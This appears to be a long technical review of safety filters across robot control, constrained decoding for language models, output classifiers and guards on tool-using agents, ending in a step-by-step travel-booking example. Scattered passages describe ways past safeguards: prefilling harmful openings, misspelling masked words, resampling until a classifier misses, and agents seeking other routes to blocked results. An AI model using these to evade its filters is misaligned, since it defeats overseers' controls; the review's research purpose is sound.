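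A filter can also help a policy that never trained with it. *VLSA* (2025) introduced the filtering method that Huang and colleagues use. It reports that, in its own tests, the filter improved obstacle avoidance by 59.16 per cent and task success by 17.25 per cent without retraining. A collision can knock over the object that the robot needs, so preventing collisions may save more trials than the filter's corrections spoil.

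### What the coverage proposition proves

Huang and colleagues support their method with a short proposition about coverage. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the added ones, and p_S the distribution of states that the robot reaches with the filter on. They measure the distance between two distributions q and r by

TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds,

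which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. If a fraction β of the training data is new, the combined distribution is

p′ = (1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν.

The proposition states that if the added demonstrations are closer to p_S than the direct ones are, then so is the combined dataset:

if TV(p_ν, p_S) < TV(p₀, p_S), then TV(p′, p_S) < TV(p₀, p_S).

The proof splits p′ − p_S into the sum of (1 − β)(p₀ − p_S) and β(p_ν − p_S). By the triangle inequality, TV(p′, p_S) is at most (1 − β)TV(p₀, p_S) + βTV(p_ν, p_S). This bound is a weighted average of the two distances, and the condition makes it smaller than TV(p₀, p_S).

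The mathematics is sound, but the proposition assumes that p_S is fixed. Huang and colleagues note that p_S depends on the policy, the filter and the environment. Retraining changes the policy, so the robot will reach different states, and the proposition doesn't establish whether the new data cover them.

For example, the table could have three regions. The direct demonstrations all pass through the centre, and the filter pushes the old policy to the left half the time. The operators therefore add demonstrations that mostly go left, with β = 0.75. The retrained policy heads left from the start. There is a second obstacle on the left, and the filter pushes the policy further left.

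| Region | Direct data | Added data | Combined data | States reached before retraining | States reached after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Left | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Far left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The direct data were at a distance of 1.0 from the states the policy reached before retraining. The combined data are only 0.2 from those states, as the proposition implies, but 1.2 from the states the policy reached after retraining. The new policy is therefore further from its training data than the old one was.

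DAgger avoids this problem by collecting data again after each round of training. Huang and colleagues collect data only once, which takes less work. This worked in their trials on these tasks, but the proposition doesn't prove that it will work on others. Its condition is also hard to check, since nobody knows p_S when the operators record the demonstrations. Even if the distance is small, that means only that the data contain the right states in about the right proportions, and the policy must still learn useful actions in those states.

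### A blocked route or an unfamiliar state

Huang and colleagues attribute the filtered policies' failures to unfamiliar states, but some may have a simpler cause. When an obstacle blocks the direct route, a policy that has learned only that route may stay in a familiar state and keep repeating a command the filter blocks, like the robot at the door in the corridor example. Varied demonstrations would help in either case, because they contain both new states and new routes.

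The drop in success rate from 30 to 5 per cent does not establish that the filter worsened distribution shift. All six successes without the filter involved a collision, so the filter ruled out the only way the policy had completed the task. Some of the drop therefore came from the constraint itself, whether or not the policy was in familiar states.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, use the term "safe dead end" for a state that a robot reaches by an action that passes the safety check, but from which its policy has no chance of completing the task safely. The definition is relative to the policy, since a different policy might still complete the task safely from the same state.

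Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated robot looking for an apple. Without intervention, the policy repeated failed forward moves and never reached the apple, with a safety cost of 23. With a filter that considered only the safety of the next action, the safety cost fell to 3, but the episode ended early without success. Their method, VICS-G, intervenes when the policy proposes an action that has just failed or led to a collision, and ranks the alternatives partly by recent experience. With it, the robot reached the apple at a safety cost of 11. The policy could finish once the repetition was broken, which is more consistent with a blocked route than with an unfamiliar state. However, the researchers selected this episode as an illustration, and in a larger test on another task, simply switching to a different action after a failure did not raise the success rate.

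Römer and colleagues' sorting task, however, suggests that blocked routes are not the only problem. The route opened again once the person's hand moved away, so if the blockage were the only problem, the policy should then have continued. But success was 37 points lower with the barrier function than with PACS, and the plotted paths show the arm outside the region of the demonstrations. Blocked routes and distribution shift probably each explain failures in different settings, with blocked routes mattering more when the obstacle is fixed.

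Some further measurements on Huang and colleagues' robot could separate them:

- **Remove the obstacle after the filter has moved the arm.** If only the route was missing, the policy should now finish. If the state was unfamiliar, it should still fail.
- **Put the arm in the same position with no obstacle present.** This tests whether the policy can act from there at all, without any influence from the obstacle on the camera images.
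- **Record what the policy proposes.** A blocked policy should repeat almost the same forward command, while a policy in an unfamiliar state is more likely to give erratic ones.
- **Measure the distance to the nearest demonstration at each failure.** If most arms stall close to demonstrated positions, unfamiliar positions can't be the main cause. Camera images need a separate measurement, because an obstacle can make the image unfamiliar even when the arm's position is not.

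Counting the interventions in each trial would show whether policies trained on varied routes recover from them or avoid triggering them.

### Filters that avoid unfamiliar states

PACS stays near the demonstrations indirectly, by following the policy's path. A filter can also treat unfamiliar states and actions as dangerous in themselves. The simplest version would estimate how common each state and action is in the training data and block the rare ones. This can fail in the same way as a collision check that looks only one step ahead, because an action may be common in the data and still lead to a state from which every later action is rare.

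Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, gave an early solution. Let P(s, a) be the density of state s and action a in the training data, and let f(s, a) be the next state. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G that satisfies two conditions for every s and a:

1. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).
2. There is a next action a′ for which G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).

The first condition guarantees that the current state and action are common in the data when G is low, and the second guarantees that the system can always continue without raising G. A filter that permits only actions with G(s, a) ≤ −log c can therefore keep the system where the density is at least c for as long as it runs. A control barrier function gives the same kind of guarantee for a physical constraint.

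The least restrictive such function is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of the max over t of −log P(s_t, a_t).

The Lyapunov density model gives each action a value G, the negative natural logarithm of the lowest density that the system must pass through if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. Suppose action A has density 0.3 but inevitably leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.001. Action B has density 0.1, and the system can stay at 0.1 afterwards. With a threshold of c = 0.05, a filter that checks only the current density allows both actions. The same threshold limits G to 3.0. G is 6.9 for A and 2.3 for B, so the Lyapunov density model allows only B.

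Kang and colleagues compute G by starting with −log P and repeatedly replacing each value with the larger of −log P(s, a) and the smallest G available at the next step. Each repetition accounts for one more future step. In practice, they train neural networks to approximate the result from recorded data.

How much freedom the filter leaves depends on the data. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless a controller corrects it. If the data come from random commands that are mostly close to zero, the system can stay in states common in the data only very near the centre. Most of the common region remains available if the data come instead from a noisy controller that keeps bringing the system back. Demonstrations that include recoveries therefore help this kind of filter as well as the policy.

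The experiments used a planner with a learned model of each system, and covered a hopping robot, a lunar lander and simulated glucose control. In Kang (2022), *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, the hopping robot falls over when the threshold c is too low, stands still when it is too high, and reaches its target only in between. At their best thresholds, Lyapunov density models did better than filters that used only the current density in several of these tasks. But Lyapunov density models learn from the same limited data as the controller, so their estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

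Later filters work from camera images. They use a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. The filter then runs reachability analysis on these predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. When the world model simulated a car entering a danger zone that was missing from its data, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would classify the move as safe.

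The safety filter UNISafe uses several networks trained to predict the next state and measures how much their predictions disagree. It counts a prediction as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold, which its developers set from held-out recordings so that few familiar transitions exceed it. The filter then uses reachability analysis to steer the robot away from both known failures and uncertain predictions.

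Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results over 1,000 starting positions were as follows:

| Filter | Safe success (%) | Failure (%) | Unfinished (%) | Filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |
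| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54 | 18 | 28 | 50.9 |

The first two filters both improved a policy that had not trained with them. UNISafe halved the failure rate, though more trials ran out of time. The other filter uses a cruder measure that doesn't separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness in the movement. It reduced failures slightly more than UNISafe did, but left more than a quarter of trials unfinished.

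The policy in this test had learned by trial and error, not from demonstrations. The 3,000 recordings used to train the world model came from the policy's own trials, so the states familiar to the filter were largely familiar to the policy. In other pairings of filter and policy, the filter can keep a robot where the filter's predictions are reliable and still take the policy into states it never encountered in training.

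Seo and colleagues recorded 720 attempts at the block-stacking game Jenga on a real robot arm to train the world model, then replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than a filter that avoided only known failures. However, it has no guarantee for the whole system, because networks can make the same wrong prediction even in familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adds a filter that compares the predicted state with the one inferred from the latest image while the robot is running, and uses the difference to set the range of possible errors it plans for. Case studies in simulation and on hardware found fewer failures without a loss of task performance.

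Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, combine this kind of filter with training. The filter learns inside a world model to avoid failures and uncertain predictions. A policy then learns through the filter in the actual environment, and the data it collects improve the world model. As the model's predictions become certain for more states, the filter becomes less restrictive. Repeating the cycle also addresses the gap in the coverage proposition, because each round collects the states that the current policy reaches with the current filter.

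In simulation, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than competing methods on a pole-balancing task and a walking task. It earned as much reward as the other safe methods or more, but less than a method that ignored safety. On the walking task, which has 17 state variables, the policy explored less beyond its initial data and its performance soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues name exploration in such large state spaces as the method's main limitation. A filter that keeps a policy away from unfamiliar states can also prevent it from collecting data about them.

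### Training the constraint into the model

A vision-language-action model can also learn a constraint through reinforcement learning after it has been trained on demonstrations. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for robots that move around simulated homes and handle objects. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA uses constrained optimisation to limit each type of safety cost, and deliberately elicits unsafe behaviour during training so that the policy can learn from it. *SafeVLA* reports that this cut the cost of safety violations by 83.58 per cent, while task performance rose by 3.85 per cent.

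Nguyen and colleagues later tested ordinary and safety-trained versions of the model on three tasks, with and without a filter that neither version had met in training. The filter chooses among the policy's likeliest actions, weighing their probability against the predicted safety margin of the next few movements. With 160 to 200 episodes per condition, the results were as follows:

| Task | Policy | Success, no filter (%) | Success, filter (%) | Safety cost, no filter | Safety cost, filter |
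|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Ordinary | 89.4 | 77.5 | 1.66 | 0.93 |
| Pick up an object | Safety-trained | 92.5 | 85.0 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Find an object | Ordinary | 78.0 | 67.5 | 7.97 | 0.93 |
| Find an object | Safety-trained | 85.0 | 81.5 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| Fetch an object | Ordinary | 48.8 | 30.8 | 15.05 | 2.97 |
| Fetch an object | Safety-trained | 57.0 | 36.6 | 3.47 | 1.74 |

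Without a filter, the safety-trained policy was safer and more successful than the ordinary policy on every task. Its average cost was 76 to 86 per cent lower.

On two of the tasks, safety training also reduced the drop in success caused by adding the filter, from 11.9 to 7.5 percentage points for picking up an object and from 10.5 to 3.5 points for finding one. In the drone experiment, a penalty for violations similarly prepared the policy for a filter it had not trained with. On the fetching task, though, the filter lowered the safety-trained policy's success by about 20 points, slightly more than the 18 points for the ordinary policy. Fetching combines finding an object with picking it up, so there are more steps at which a correction can leave the robot stuck.

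The kind of filter mattered at least as much as the training. VICS-G, which leaves most actions unchanged, kept success within 2.5 points of the unfiltered policy in all six rows of the table. It also reduced the safety cost in every row, but by only 1.9 to 57.5 per cent, compared with 36 to 88 per cent for the stricter filter. Some of the stricter filter's advantage came from shorter episodes, which gave the robot less time to do damage.

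SafeVLA, like other methods that train in a soft constraint, leaves some violations, as the safety costs in the table show. *ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses part of this problem during training. It estimates which states the robot can still keep safe, and trains the policy to pursue its task within that region and to recover near the edge. Across five benchmarks, its average safety cost was 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Improvement on both measures suggests that SafeVLA's remaining violations were not simply a necessary result of completing more tasks.

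## Language models under token masks and output classifiers

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. When a filter corrects a token, the corrected token becomes part of the state exactly as the filter left it, whereas a correction to a robot's movement reaches the policy only through motors and sensors.

Developers filter text with token masks, which act on every token, and with output classifiers, which judge a longer passage, usually a whole answer.

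### How a mask changes the output

Token masking, which engineers call constrained decoding, is action masking applied to text. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, removes the others, and scales up the probabilities of those that remain.

Suppose a model writes two-token texts. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. A is followed by another A with probability 0.99 or by C with probability 0.01, and B is always followed by D. A rule forbids the text AA. A mask can enforce the rule, and so can letting the model write freely, discarding the text if it is AA and trying again.

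| Text | No rule | Mask | Discard and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| AC | 0.009 | 0.900 | 0.083 |
| BD | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.917 |

The mask allows A as a first token because AC is a permitted text. Once the model has written A, the mask leaves only C, so AC receives all the probability of the forbidden text AA and becomes nine times as likely as BD. Discarding forbidden texts instead preserves the model's own distribution over permitted texts. It divides the probability of each one by the same total, 0.109, so BD stays about 11 times as likely as AC. However, discarding takes about nine attempts on average, and it can take far too many for long texts with many chances to break the rule.

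*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a real case in which a programmer using PyTorch 2.0 wants the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, `matrix_rank`, has a probability of 57.44 per cent, but that function no longer exists in version 2.0. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is correct and has a probability of 19.21 per cent. With a mask, the model still writes `matrix_`, but the mask then blocks `rank`, so the model completes the name as `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask raises the probability of that wrong function from 0.20 to 57.70 per cent.

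### Feasible mass

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a mask changes each step. The feasible mass, α, is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens. Masking changes a permitted token's probability from p to p/α.

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average, over the tokens the masked model chooses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. That ratio is 1/α for every permitted token, so the distortion at one step is

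ln(1/α) = −ln α.

The distortion is 0 when the mask removes nothing (α = 1), 0.69 when α is 0.5, and 4.61 when α is 0.01.

The distortions of successive steps add up. In the example, the first step has α = 1, and the second has α = 0.01 after A and α = 1 after B, so the mask's average total distortion is 0.9 × 4.61, or 4.14. Discarding forbidden texts gives a total distortion of −ln 0.109, or 2.22, which is the minimum for any method that outputs only permitted texts. The mask makes the smallest possible change at each step, but its total distortion is nearly twice that minimum. Similarly, a robot filter that makes the smallest correction at each moment can cause more distortion than necessary over a whole task.

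A forced token also becomes context for the tokens after it. Suppose a program needs the model's answer in JSON, a data format that begins with a curly bracket, but the model would normally begin with "The answer is". The mask forces the bracket, then a quotation mark, a field name and a colon. The model must then choose the answer after an opening it would rarely have written itself, which is a covariate shift where the states are texts.

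Low feasible mass does not prove that the output will be worse. Most models were trained on many JSON files and may continue well after a bracket they were unlikely to generate without the mask. The distortion measures only how far the mask shifts a model's output distribution, so the answers have to be tested to find out whether the shift does harm.

### The cost of a fixed format

Reddy and colleagues tested six models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt that described the required format, and the same prompt with a mask. They also tested a remedy in which the model first writes a free draft, then writes the formatted answer under the mask with the draft in its context. The shares of correct answers were as follows:

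| Model | Plain prompt (%) | Format in prompt (%) | Format in prompt and mask (%) | Draft, then mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. Adding the mask lowered them by another 9.4 to 27.6 points. Drafting recovered nearly all of the loss from the mask for the smallest model but only a third of it for the 7B model. Drafting raised the average score under a mask from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent across all six models and four sets of problems.

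Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to low feasible mass. In one of their examples, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the result in a single JSON field. The feasible mass is near zero for the first few tokens, and the masked model answers 27. With a draft, it gives the correct answer, 14.

But 27 is also the result of the first step of the calculation, dividing 81 by 3. A format with only an answer field leaves no room for working, and language models do much better at mathematics when they can write out their steps. A draft lets the model write out its steps as well as raising the feasible mass, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from forced tokens and how much from missing steps. Adding a field for the working would help separate the two.

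### When a mask helps

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested such a format, and concluded in October 2026 that masks usually help. Their argument starts with a short proof. Keep the prompt, the required format and the model's working the same, and suppose that the mask permits the correct answer y. If α₁ to α_T are the feasible masses along the tokens of y, then

P_mask(y) = P(y)/(α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T) ≥ P(y).

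No α is above 1, so masking can't make the correct answer less likely. The gain is larger when the mask removes more wrong options along the way.

This is compatible with the earlier example. If BD is the correct text, its probability is 0.1 with or without the mask, so the mask does no harm. Discarding forbidden texts would have raised that probability to 0.917. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues compare the mask with a model that is free to give forbidden answers, all of which count as wrong. *AdapTrack* compares it with the best way of enforcing the same rule, so a mask that does no harm in the first comparison can still do poorly in this one.

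The experiments used open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one format, the model put both its working and its answer into JSON. In another, it worked in ordinary text and then gave the answer in JSON, with the mask acting only on that last part. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Working in JSON, no mask (%) | Working in JSON, mask (%) | Working first, no mask (%) | Working first, mask (%) |
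|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.6 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 93.9 |

The mask raised the score in every row and both formats. Some of the gains came from making answers readable to the test. Without a mask, only 0.2 per cent of Gemma's JSON answers followed the format exactly, and the test counted all the others as wrong, even if they contained the right number. A mask that enforces only the format changes almost nothing when the model already follows it. When Qwen3 8B had to join the last letters of eight names, all its unmasked JSON was valid, and it scored 34.4 per cent with and without such a mask.

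Masks that also used knowledge about the answer improved scores more. In a version with four names, the answer must have four letters. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its working, then wrote "oya" as its answer. Under a mask that required four letters, it wrote "oyaa". With Llama 3 8B, enforcing the format alone left the score at 53.6 per cent, while requiring four letters raised it to 71.0.

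Masks on the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score by 6.6 per cent on a set of competition problems. The proof doesn't cover such masks, because the reasoning is no longer the same in both cases.

It also does not cover the comparison by Reddy and colleagues, in which unmasked models could write out their working and got credit for a correct answer in any format. Their result applies when a program needs the required format from the first token and the alternative is a free-form answer. The result of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues applies when the format is required either way, the correct answer fits it, and the model has finished its working. Both papers support letting the model work in free text and masking only the final answer.

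Llama 3 8B scored 71.0 per cent on the four-name task when it worked through the problem before answering, and 2.0 per cent when it did its working inside masked JSON. In the later paper, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues attribute gaps like this to the prompt and format, because unmasked JSON did no better, but this claim needs more evidence. The model scored zero without the mask, and on the eight-name version none of its unmasked JSON was valid. A score of zero for unreadable answers is weak evidence about whether the mask harmed the working.

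### Rules that forbid correct answers

The proof also fails if the mask forbids a correct answer. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, using a mask that checks TypeScript programs as the model writes them. The checker doesn't support several legitimate features of the language, including calls to a function that the program defines further down.

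Across six models, programs generated under the mask passed their tests less often in nearly every setting. In one case, a model was about to call `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined later. The mask allowed `is` but not the rest, so the model completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that checks for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, this kind of substitution set off a loop in which the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

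Biagiola and colleagues then trained two models to write programs that the checker accepts. The reward depended only on the checker, not on whether the program worked. On the HumanEval programming problems, the larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, changed as follows:

| | No mask (%) | Mask (%) | Loss from the mask (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.3 | 72.3 | 10.0 |
| After training | 82.0 | 77.6 | 4.4 |

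This is the closest text equivalent of preparing a policy for its filter. The checker stayed the same and the unmasked score hardly changed, so the recovered points are the part of the loss caused by the model being unprepared. But the training problems came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the gain on new problems may be smaller. The gap almost closed for the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, but mainly because the unmasked score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 per cent.

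Forbidding even a trivial formatting choice can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Biagiola and colleagues asked models to write TOML configuration files. A mask that allowed every valid file raised the share of exact matches from 31.3 to 48.1 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, and made no difference to a model with 80 billion parameters. When they then forbade the optional space before an equals sign, which doesn't affect a file's meaning, the larger model's share of exact matches fell from 62.5 to 1.9 per cent, and nearly all its attempts exceeded the time or token limit. Forbidding comments had no such effect. The damage seems to depend on how strongly the model's usual output relies on the forbidden item, rather than on how much the rule appears to restrict.

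*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) reports the same kind of breakdown in a model that wrote video game scripts under a token mask. The masked model succeeded more often than either the same model or a leading commercial model without a mask. It failed only when the mask left it in a position from which it repeated itself indefinitely.

### Going back after a forbidden token

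A mask corrects the current token but can't undo the earlier choice that led to the problem. *AdapTrack* adds a way to undo it. In the AC and BD example, AA turns out to be forbidden after the model writes A. Given that constraint, A should have a probability of 0.083, but the model chose it with a probability of 0.9. The program therefore keeps A with probability 0.083/0.9, or about 0.092, and otherwise goes back and writes B. The overall probability of A is then 0.9 × 0.092, or 0.083.

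Li, Li and Li tested the method on functions whose names had changed between two versions of a library. With the newer version, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the right name in 6.0 per cent of cases with no mask, 11.0 per cent with a mask and 50.6 per cent with backtracking. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B were 21.7, 35.6 and 49.3 per cent. Evidently the model could produce many of the correct names that it missed with a mask.

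The benefit was smaller in general programming. On HumanEval, the same Qwen model scored 65.4 per cent with no mask, 64.2 with a mask and 69.2 with backtracking. On another set of problems, StarCoder2 7B scored 54.4 per cent with backtracking, better than with the mask but worse than the 56.7 per cent with no mask. Li, Li and Li attribute this to limits in the checker. Although backtracking can restore the model's relative probabilities for permitted programs, it can't recover a correct program that the checker rejects.

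### Tests with forbidden content

Almost all these experiments concern formats or code, and none tests a safety rule. The closest ones forbid ordinary words or letters. Safety usually depends on what a whole passage means, which is hard to judge one token at a time.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask to forbid both words and allow only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points, to between 76.0 and 85.8 per cent. The models mostly expressed the same judgement in other words, although the prompt still asked for the forbidden ones. But each answer was a single word, so errors had little chance to compound.

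In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) tested longer texts by asking Mistral 7B for passages of up to 200 tokens that avoided a particular vowel. Four AI researchers scored each passage on its quality and on whether it kept to the spirit of the rule, without knowing which method had produced it. Passages that contained the forbidden vowel automatically got the lowest score on the second measure.

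| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Spirit of the rule (1 to 3) | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Mask | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Go back part of the way | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| Restart after each error | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321.0 |

The masked model often satisfied the rule by misspelling words. It wrote "unches" for "inches", or replaced a forbidden letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same. In a history of artificial intelligence written without the letter A, the spelling got worse as the text went on, and a late sentence contains "thm brgth mchr to lf understnding". Each misspelled word became context for the next, so the errors compounded. Restarting scored badly because it usually reached the limit of 2,000 model runs after a few words.

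Melcer and colleagues' own method goes back a variable but usually short distance, and it came close to the quality of unfiltered text. With only 25 passages per method and one rater for each passage, small differences in the table mean little. But the misspellings suggest that if a safety filter masks a dangerous word, the model may give the same instructions with the word spelled differently.

### Output classifiers

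A classifier can evaluate meaning because it takes the whole passage as input. Its effect on later inputs depends on what the service does with a rejected answer.

**Ending the exchange.** The service withholds the answer and closes the conversation, so the model receives no later inputs from it that could drift from the training distribution. If the classifier flagged the answer by mistake, the user loses the whole conversation as well as the answer.

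**Resampling.** The service discards the answer and samples another from the same input. This is the discard-and-retry method from the AC and BD example, so it preserves the model's relative probabilities among permitted answers. Each attempt starts from a familiar state. If the conversation continues, the answer left in the history is one the model wrote, although it may be one the model would rarely have given.

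Resampling has a different weakness, because every attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss a harmful answer. Suppose that 95 per cent of a model's answers to some request are harmful, and that the classifier passes all the harmless answers and 2 per cent of the harmful ones. If the service stops after one attempt, the user receives a harmful answer 1.9 per cent of the time. If it resamples until an answer passes, the figure rises to 0.019/(0.05 + 0.019), or about 28 per cent.

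When an output classifier blocks an answer, the service may replace it with a refusal and continue the conversation. The model then reads a refusal it did not write, perhaps to a harmless question it would have answered. This can shift later inputs, as can a notice that a filter has blocked an agent's tool call. Developers train models on many refusals, so the refusal itself is probably familiar, but a refusal of a harmless question is not. The model may then treat the topic as forbidden and refuse the next question too. A direct test would compare the model's answers to the next harmless question in the same conversations with and without a mistaken refusal.

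How often this happens depends on the rate of over-refusal, or refusal of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that Anthropic's classifiers against dangerous requests raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for a later version. If each exchange carried that risk independently, a conversation of 50 exchanges would contain at least one refusal 17 per cent of the time at the older rate and 2.5 per cent at the newer one. Some of those refusals would be justified, so the rate of mistakes is lower. At such rates, most users will never encounter the side effects of the third kind of classifier, but people who work on subjects close to the forbidden ones will encounter them more often.

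### Constraints learned in training

Developers can avoid interventions if the model itself declines dangerous requests, but what it learned may not hold in situations outside its training data.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of training depends on the kind of training. They tested how often older Claude models misbehaved in a set of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the models' scores on it but not on separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

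Training that looked quite unlike the test generalized better. Documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well both helped. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and the best results came from teaching the model to explain why one action was better than another.

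One reason demonstrations fall short is that the same examples are consistent with more than one rule, and what a model learned earlier affects which rule it adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of behaviour, and the models could still end up with different values. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof for robots relies on a similar ambiguity, in which identical demonstrations require opposite corrections in states they don't cover.

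Narrow generalisation remains a problem despite these successes. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An output classifier also depends on its training data, but it can catch the model's failures if it doesn't fail on the same requests.

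Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model learns to open with a refusal, but its training includes few examples of what to do once a harmful answer has begun. An attacker can exploit this gap by supplying the opening words, and a mask that forces a cooperative opening could have the same effect by accident.

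As a remedy, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on harmful answers that break off after some number of tokens and turn into a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model complied in 42.1 per cent of cases before this training and 2.8 per cent after it. With the first 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. Like DAgger, the method shows the model the correct action in states that ordinary demonstrations leave out, but the researchers construct those states instead of waiting for the model to reach them.

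In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) went further and taught a model to produce a special token that discards what it has written and starts again. The share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B fell from 6.1 to 1.5 per cent, with no loss of helpfulness. Discarding the text removes it from the answer, whereas a refusal halfway through leaves the harmful opening visible to the user. Both methods prepare a model for its own harmful openings, but neither trains it on the states that an outside filter creates, such as a misspelled word under a mask or a refusal that the model never wrote.

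## Tool-using agents whose actions are blocked

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a search function, a booking system or a command line. At each step it reads its context, which contains the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a tool call that names a tool and its arguments. A program runs the call and adds the result to the context.

A guard is a safety filter between the agent and its tools. It can be a set of fixed rules, a second language model, or a classifier like the one in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. When the guard blocks a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives a refusal instead of a result. Nothing outside the conversation has changed, but the agent's context for its next decision now includes the refusal. For an agent trained without a guard, this can be both a dynamics mismatch, because the same call returned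 a result in training, and a covariate shift, because refusals may have been rare in training.

An agent has a record of the blocked call in its context, so it can try something else, unlike a robot policy without memory. Some agents also look for another way to get the result that the guard blocked.

### A business trip, step by step

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a company's travel rules. The agent must check the distance before it books anything. It may not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres, and it may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

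1. The agent tries to book a train. The guard, MENTOR, blocks the call because the agent hasn't checked the distance. The refusal quotes the rule and gives the exact call to make first.
2. The agent tries to book a flight, and the guard blocks it for the same reason.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 kilometres. The guard allows this call and adds a reminder that the trip still needs a booking.
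4. The agent tries to book a business-class seat. The guard blocks the call and proposes the same booking in economy.
5. The agent books the economy seat. The guard now allows it to end the task, which it would have refused at any earlier step.

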